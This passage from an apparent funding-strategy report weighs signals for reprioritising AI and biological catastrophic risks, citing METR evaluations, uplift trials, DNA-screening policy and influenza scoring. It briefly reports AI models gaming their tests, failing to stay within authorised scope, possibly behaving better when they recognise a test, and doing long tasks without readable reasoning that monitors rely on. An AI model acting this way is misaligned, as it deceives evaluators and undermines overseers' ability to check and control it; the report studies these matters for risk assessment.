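The concerned group's estimates would have fallen furthest after good news about alignment. Besides an agreed solution, they named a language model that never describes violence, whatever anyone types, and still performs well at other tasks. Such a model would have lowered their median from 25% to 8%. Several said they cared mainly about the theoretical understanding that such a guarantee would require, rather than about violence itself.

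No such result is generally accepted. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence in the other direction, since a model that games its tests is not doing what its testers intended. Such cheating also makes the measurements behind other signals less reliable.

A less obvious warning sign is how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. Developers can read written reasoning for signs that a model is planning something harmful, so long tasks done without it are harder to supervise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task Astra can do this way at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same project's earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because it nearly reached the ceiling of these tests too. This method of supervision may weaken sooner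 than expected, though the result does not show that Astra has harmful aims.

### Signals that would lower the priority

Slow adoption is the signal that sceptics of rapid change mention most. McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits was unchanged at 37%. This is evidence against sudden economic upheaval, but weaker evidence against a loss of control, because a few AI companies could speed up their own research even if most other firms got little from the technology.

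Reliability would be a better sign. A system that succeeds half the time needs someone to check everything it does, so Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the length at which models succeed 80% of the time more useful. It gives these readings from METR's data:

| Model | Release | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
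| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Between the first and last of these models, the task length at 50% success more than doubled, while the length at 80% rose by about 40%. If the curve for Opus 4.6 kept its shape, the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about 18 minutes. These figures suggest that reliability is falling behind, as do Naam's data from OpenAI. However, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 at 80% runs from 27 to 170 minutes, and METR finds that the two lengths have followed very similar trends over the years. A funder should wait for at least a year of flat readings at 80% before treating reliability as stalled.

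Working safeguards would lower the risk most directly. For example, the directors could require outside testers to find no unauthorised action in 300 varied runs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be only 5%. A clean result would be a large improvement on 29.2%, but a model might behave better when it recognised a test, and companies run far more than 300 agents. Even a rate of one in 10,000 could produce incidents every day. The directors should therefore also require a long period without serious incidents in real use.

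Effective safeguards wouldn't necessarily move AI risk down the ranking. If few companies used them, funding their adoption might do more good than any earlier research grant.

### Whether the signals changed priorities

The clearest change of priority came before most of these readings. In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its work towards AI, citing the possibility that AGI would arrive by about 2030. It was responding to forecasts and the general speed of progress rather than to a threshold it had published beforehand. It also did not name a reading that would reverse the decision, so if progress slowed, it could stay committed to AI for longer than the evidence justified.

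Funders also put more money into the field. Open Philanthropy, for instance, announced in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on a single round of technical AI safety grants. But a larger AI budget doesn't show that AI rose relative to pandemics or nuclear war, since a foundation may also have increased its spending on those risks. To show that a signal had changed the ranking, a funder would have to publish each risk's share of its spending before and after the signal and explain why the shares changed.

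Incidents had the fastest effect within the AI companies. OpenAI paused training twice within about two months, and in September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions were costly, but OpenAI chose its response after each event, so nobody could have known in advance how it would respond to an incident.

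On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was speeding up, but it ended only seven weeks after the essay, too soon to tell whether the call had failed. The finding does indicate how much the company would have to change to slow down.

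Anthropic had also rewritten its most important trigger before ever using it. Under its earlier policy, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and *Semafor* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in front. But that argument applied equally when Anthropic made the pledge, and a significant lead is hardest to hold when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

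A little over eight months later, METR's staff suggested that Anthropic had crossed one of its thresholds. The old policy might not have required a pause even then, since METR judged the risk from the July models to be low. Still, anyone relying on the original pledge would have been expecting a response that no longer existed. The foundation can use a company's threshold as a signal, but it should pair it with a response that the foundation itself controls. Its board should have to publish a reason and wait perhaps six months before weakening that response.

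## Signals for changing the priority of biological risk

The foundation also needs triggers for its biology programme. The best-studied candidate is uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves what a person can do. Forecasters have said how particular findings about uplift would change their estimates of biological risk, and some of those findings are now available. But a pandemic could also start without help from AI, so the directors have to watch influenza in animals, laboratory accidents and the world's ability to detect outbreaks.

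### The 2025 forecast

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI systems had, by early 2026, matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test on troubleshooting difficult laboratory experiments. This was one of 13 possible AI abilities that the participants considered. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% comes to 3%, and one of 1.5% comes to 14%.

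An epidemic of that size would be far smaller than the tournament's catastrophe of about 800 million deaths. If epidemics followed the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism, about one in 90 of those that reached 100,000 deaths would go on to kill 800 million people (8,000^(−0.5) ≈ 0.011). The yearly risk of a catastrophe would then rise from about 0.003% to 0.017%. The share may be higher than one in 90, because a contagious disease that has already killed 100,000 people has evidently escaped control.

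Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that o3 got 43.8% of the questions right, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. A year later, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

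One of the experts' warning signs had appeared about five years early, and anyone who had answered consistently should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. Estimates don't seem to have risen. When the institute ran another survey several months after the o3 result, the median of 77 superforecasters and experts was again 0.3%. The two panels weren't the same, so this doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, but a fivefold rise should have shown up in the median.

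The experts probably thought the test was harder than it was. They may have assumed that any AI system able to pass it could also do much else in a laboratory, and their 1.5% estimate was for a world with such a system. A general-purpose model passing the test was weaker evidence than they had expected. Before adopting a signal, the directors should therefore ask forecasters what else they assume would be true if it appeared.

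The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year, but two safeguards together would lower it to 0.4%. That would remove nearly 90% of the risk added by AI (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). Under the first safeguard, AI companies would keep their best models private and stop users from getting around the models' refusals. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen both customers and orders. Neither safeguard was fully in place by November 2026.

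### The novice trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without some of their usual safety filters, and nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

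Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase but weak evidence against a modest one.

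Hong and colleagues found signs of a modest effect. People with language models had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

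Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
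| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected AI to take until after 2030 to pass a written test that it had already passed, but they greatly overestimated AI in the laboratory.

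Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also asked which results from a repeat of the trial with newer models would change these estimates. If 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the people with models succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters expected lower success rates with models, with median forecasts of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

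According to these answers, a fivefold improvement in a laboratory would roughly double the risk, whereas the experts in the earlier survey said that matching virologists on a written test would multiply it by five. The laboratory result should be the stronger evidence because it is much closer to the harm, so this mismatch is another reason to distrust the 1.5% figure.

### When a test and a trial disagree

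The results of the written test and the trial can both be right, because the test measures how accurately a model answers questions, while the trial measures what a beginner can do with the model's help. The test can overstate the danger because a beginner may ask the wrong question, miss a wrong answer or lack the manual skill to use a correct one.

The gap between what language models can do and what novices can do with them appears even in tasks that involve no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written, coding and planning problems in biology. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, but they scored only 28% on the virology test, about half of what the latest models score on their own.

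*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that the laboratory trial's result may already be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with language models as having chosen suitable materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both suitable materials and a suitable method. The others had often received bad advice from a model. Of the 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have had better manual skills. Still, newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat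 of the trial could find more uplift.

Other evidence from 2026 shows that practical work is still difficult for AI. In Reilly, Damon and McKinnon's *LabBench* (2026), AI agents received the records of real laboratory projects and had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. The test has only 20 tasks and comes from a company that works on this problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google and MIT, which similarly found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

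Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that an attack has many steps and all of them must succeed. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall, and help with a few of them still leaves the total very low. The chance that any one attempt succeeds does stay low, but it could still rise substantially. If AI raised three of the seven chances to 90%, the total would go from 0.8% to 4.6%, nearly six times as high. How much that increase matters depends on how many people try. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim points out that very few people want to commit terrorism. Few of those people have the skills, and lack of skill is the barrier that AI could lower.

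Planners can use both kinds of result if they attach different responses to them. Written tests are cheap, and testers can run them within days of a model's release, so they are suitable for triggering small steps. A laboratory trial is slower. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when companies had already released newer models. The foundation could set two triggers:

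- If a new model gains ten percentage points on a virology test that earlier models hadn't reached the limit of, the foundation pays for a repeat of the laboratory trial with that model.
- If at least 25% of the people with models complete the core tasks, and at most 10% of those without, the board votes within 60 days on moving $20 million from the reserve to pandemic protection.

A trial of the same size would very probably detect a difference between 25% and 5%. But an expensive response that takes two years to prepare can't always wait for a trial, so some of the preparation should start at the first trigger. It also makes sense to favour projects, such as vaccines, that would be useful whichever result turned out to be the better guide.

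The novice trial also leaves out the people most likely to succeed. Trained biologists can spot bad advice and already have the manual skill, so AI could make them dangerous before it does beginners. Anthropic tested this in 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview, using written plans rather than lab work. Biologists with PhDs wrote considerably better plans with the model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. No comparable laboratory trial appears to exist with experts, or with novices using 2026 models, and a funder could pay for either.

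### What AI companies have decided

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because, according to the Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

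A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger will act earlier than one that waits for proof. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the 2025 announcements are compatible with the disappointing result of the novice trial. The announcements are weak evidence about the level of risk and better evidence that some protection now exists.

How well that protection works is in dispute. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies had obtained detailed and alarming answers from several of them. The companies replied that the information was already public and would not enable anyone to cause harm in practice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had similarly concluded that earlier models added little to what an attacker could find on the internet.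 Reading chatbot answers cannot settle the dispute, because it depends on what people can do with them. As long as some companies publish their models for anyone to download and modify, the first of the experts' two safeguards is only partly in place.

Actual misuse would be a much stronger signal, though a late one. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. That absence is only mildly reassuring, because such projects would be rare and secret even if the danger were real.

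### Biological design tools

Some AI systems work with proteins and genomes instead of ordinary language. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates these biological design tools from chatbots because chatbots could increase the number of people able to cause harm, while design tools could increase how much harm a skilled team could cause. The two could also combine if a chatbot operated a design tool for someone who didn't know how to use it.

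Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used such tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people and might one day treat infections. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model can do this, so a signal based on the computing power used in training would miss it. Tests of general chatbots would miss it too.

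For now, the US government is mostly monitoring computer-based biological design rather than restricting it. A July 2026 policy ended federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy mostly exempts work done purely on computers but creates a group of officials to monitor developments. The funding ban applies if someone plans to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. The policy therefore restricts work where the physical danger starts and leaves useful research alone, but it makes the step from design to real DNA more important.

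### Checks on DNA orders

Most laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American efforts to screen these orders back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Companies started to screen voluntarily in the following decade. In 2024 a government framework made buying from companies that screen orders a condition of federal research funding, but the government withdrew the framework for revision a year later.

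Its replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 units of genetic code, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A government agency will test the screening software. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

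One of the foundation's forecasting questions was whether US federal law would, by the end of 2028, require DNA companies to check who their customers are. The new policy doesn't meet that condition, because it applies only to buyers with federal money and a future president could revise it. The testing also depends on funding that nobody has guaranteed. A board that had loosely defined its signal as "the US tightens DNA rules" would now disagree about whether the policy counted.

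Experts disagree about how much attention to give screening next. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills that would do so are before both chambers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did leaders of American DNA companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports screening but considers it one measure among many. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that she would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, because these also help against natural pandemics, and that she notes DNA machines already in use fall outside the rules.

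Both positions fit a single ranking that changes over time. While a bill has broad support but hasn't passed, a small grant for advocacy or technical advice could affect a whole industry, so screening deserves a high priority. Once Congress has passed a good law, more advocacy would achieve little, and Gronvall's vaccines should move ahead of screening. If Congress passed a law but didn't fund the testing agency, the best grant might be for better screening software.

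Foreign suppliers are the main gap in an American screening law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that companies abroad may adopt the American rules to keep their American customers, and describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. The experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% on the assumption that all major economies had made screening compulsory. Screening in part of one country's market is not enough reason for the directors to lower their own estimate that far.

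### Mirror-image organisms

Proteins are built from molecules that can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use almost entirely the same form. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a bacterium built entirely from mirror-image molecules might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try and that funders not support such work.

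Mirror organisms are unusual because the danger could be enormous but preventing it would still require giving up very little. Few scientists want to make one, and a ban would still permit most of the useful work, since mirror-image molecules that can't reproduce already have uses in medicine. If the warning is right, it would be far too late to raise the priority after a first successful experiment. The directors would do better to watch what research funders allow and how quickly scientists learn to build simple cells from their parts.

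Pravda.ru's *Singapore Establishes Framework to Block Synthetic Mirror Life Creation* reports that Singapore's public funders have refused to pay for projects to create mirror life. Pravda.ru is unreliable, so the foundation should confirm this with the funders before counting it. If most large funders made similar commitments, mirror life would need only enough attention to check that they kept them. It would deserve more if one major funder declined to commit, or if progress on artificial cells made the ten-year estimate look too long.

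### Pandemic influenza

Health agencies score influenza viruses that circulate in animals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has an Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, and the World Health Organization has a similar one. CDC's experts give a virus 1 to 10 points on each of ten criteria. These include how well it attaches to cells in the human airway, how easily it spreads between laboratory animals, how many people have some immunity, and how often it has infected humans.

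The tool then combines the points into two weighted averages, one for how likely the virus is to start spreading easily between people and one for how badly it would affect public health if it did. Human infections get more weight in the first, and disease severity gets more in the second. CDC uses the scores to decide which viruses need candidate vaccines and more research. The scores aren't probabilities, so a score of 6 doesn't mean a virus is twice as likely to cause a pandemic as one that scores 3, and the scores can't be compared directly with estimates of AI risk.

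The H5N1 bird flu that reached American dairy cattle in 2024 scored as a moderate risk on both questions. By early 2025 it had infected about 70 people in the United States, most of them farm workers, with no known spread from person to person. Such spread is the obvious trigger, so a cluster of cases among people who had no contact with animals should lead to a meeting within days, because the virus would spread around the world before the next annual review.

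The scores also cover only viruses that someone has sampled. In 2009, after health agencies had worried for years mainly about bird flu in Asia, a pandemic virus emerged from pigs in Mexico. A funder that follows the scores should also check how many farms and markets are being tested, because a fall in testing would shorten the list of worrying viruses without making anybody safer.

Protection against a biological risk can change even when the risk's scores do not. In 2025 the US health department cancelled a contract with Moderna to develop a vaccine against pandemic influenza and began to close 22 other projects on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. SFist also reported that the government had cut some biodefence funding and left important posts empty. Even if the viruses had not changed, these cuts would be a reason to give pandemic influenza more attention,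 because an outbreak would do more harm and a private grant would overlap less with public spending.

### Accidents and detection

Laboratory accidents are easier to count than attacks, though the counts are poor. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the US Defense Department sent live anthrax bacteria to other laboratories for years, and that officials found unlicensed laboratories only by accident. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the virus infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. These cases show that even professional laboratories let dangerous pathogens out. As with AI incidents, the directors should track accidents and near misses per laboratory, rather than the total, where reporting is compulsory.

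The American ban on funding the most dangerous experiments should somewhat lower the risk of accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. If so, and if American experiments are as risky as others, stopping all of them would remove a quarter of that risk. But the ban covers only federal money, although it also reaches some research abroad, and scientists may move the work elsewhere. A foundation could reasonably lower its estimate of the accident risk by perhaps a tenth, then check whether published research of this kind becomes rarer.

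Detection reduces the harm from an outbreak whatever caused it. If infections double every five days, finding the outbreak 20 days earlier means finding it four doublings earlier, when there are a sixteenth as many infections. But the advantage lasts only if someone acts on the warning, which depends on vaccines, hospitals and officials with authority to respond.

Present capacity looks weak in places. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* links to a report that the start-up Radical Numerics has built a model that, according to the company, can recognise natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection. This claim needs an outside test. The same list includes a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that the United States isn't fully ready to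 work out who was behind an attack. A good signal for the whole field would be the time between the start of a surprise drill and the first correct alarm. If that time fell from three weeks to three days and stayed there, the next grant should probably go to response.

Any trigger that counts pathogen detections should adjust for the number of samples, because a country that starts testing its wastewater may report alarming pathogens more often even as its people become safer.

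### When better protection lowers the priority

Large funding announcements can have little effect on how neglected a problem is. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab spent all of this over five years, it would spend about $80 million a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on preventing engineered pandemics, so the lab would increase that by 4–8%. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would do 4–7% less good, which isn't enough to change a ranking. The effect will be even smaller because some of the money will go to medical research.

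Successful safeguards could have a larger effect. If the experts' two safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, the importance of the problem would fall to about a third. That is a drop of one point on the 80,000 Hours scale, and the organisation wants a difference of four points before it is confident that one problem ranks above another. The foundation would have a good reason to move some money out of the biology programme, but not to close it.

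The money saved could still be spent on biological risk, particularly on vaccines and detection, which would be relatively more valuable than before. Both safeguards stop people from obtaining dangerous knowledge or materials, so most of the remaining 0.4% would come from causes that they don't address, such as accidents and attackers who already have what they need. Because the first safeguard concerns AI models, the AI programme may have paid for part of the reduction in biological risk. If so, a board that compared the two programmes only by the risks named in their titles would wrongly credit that part to the biological programme.

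Cases can also fall because a protective measure is working, even though the underlying risk remains. For several years, a strain of H7N9 bird flu scored highest in the CDC's tool, with 6.5 for its chance of spreading and 7.5 for its impact. It caused more than 700 known human infections in China in the 2016–17 season. China then vaccinated its poultry, and human cases almost disappeared. The drop was a good reason to spend less on new work against H7N9, but not to stop vaccinating poultry. A trigger for lowering a priority should specify which spending will end and which must continue, and name someone to check a year later that the protection still works.
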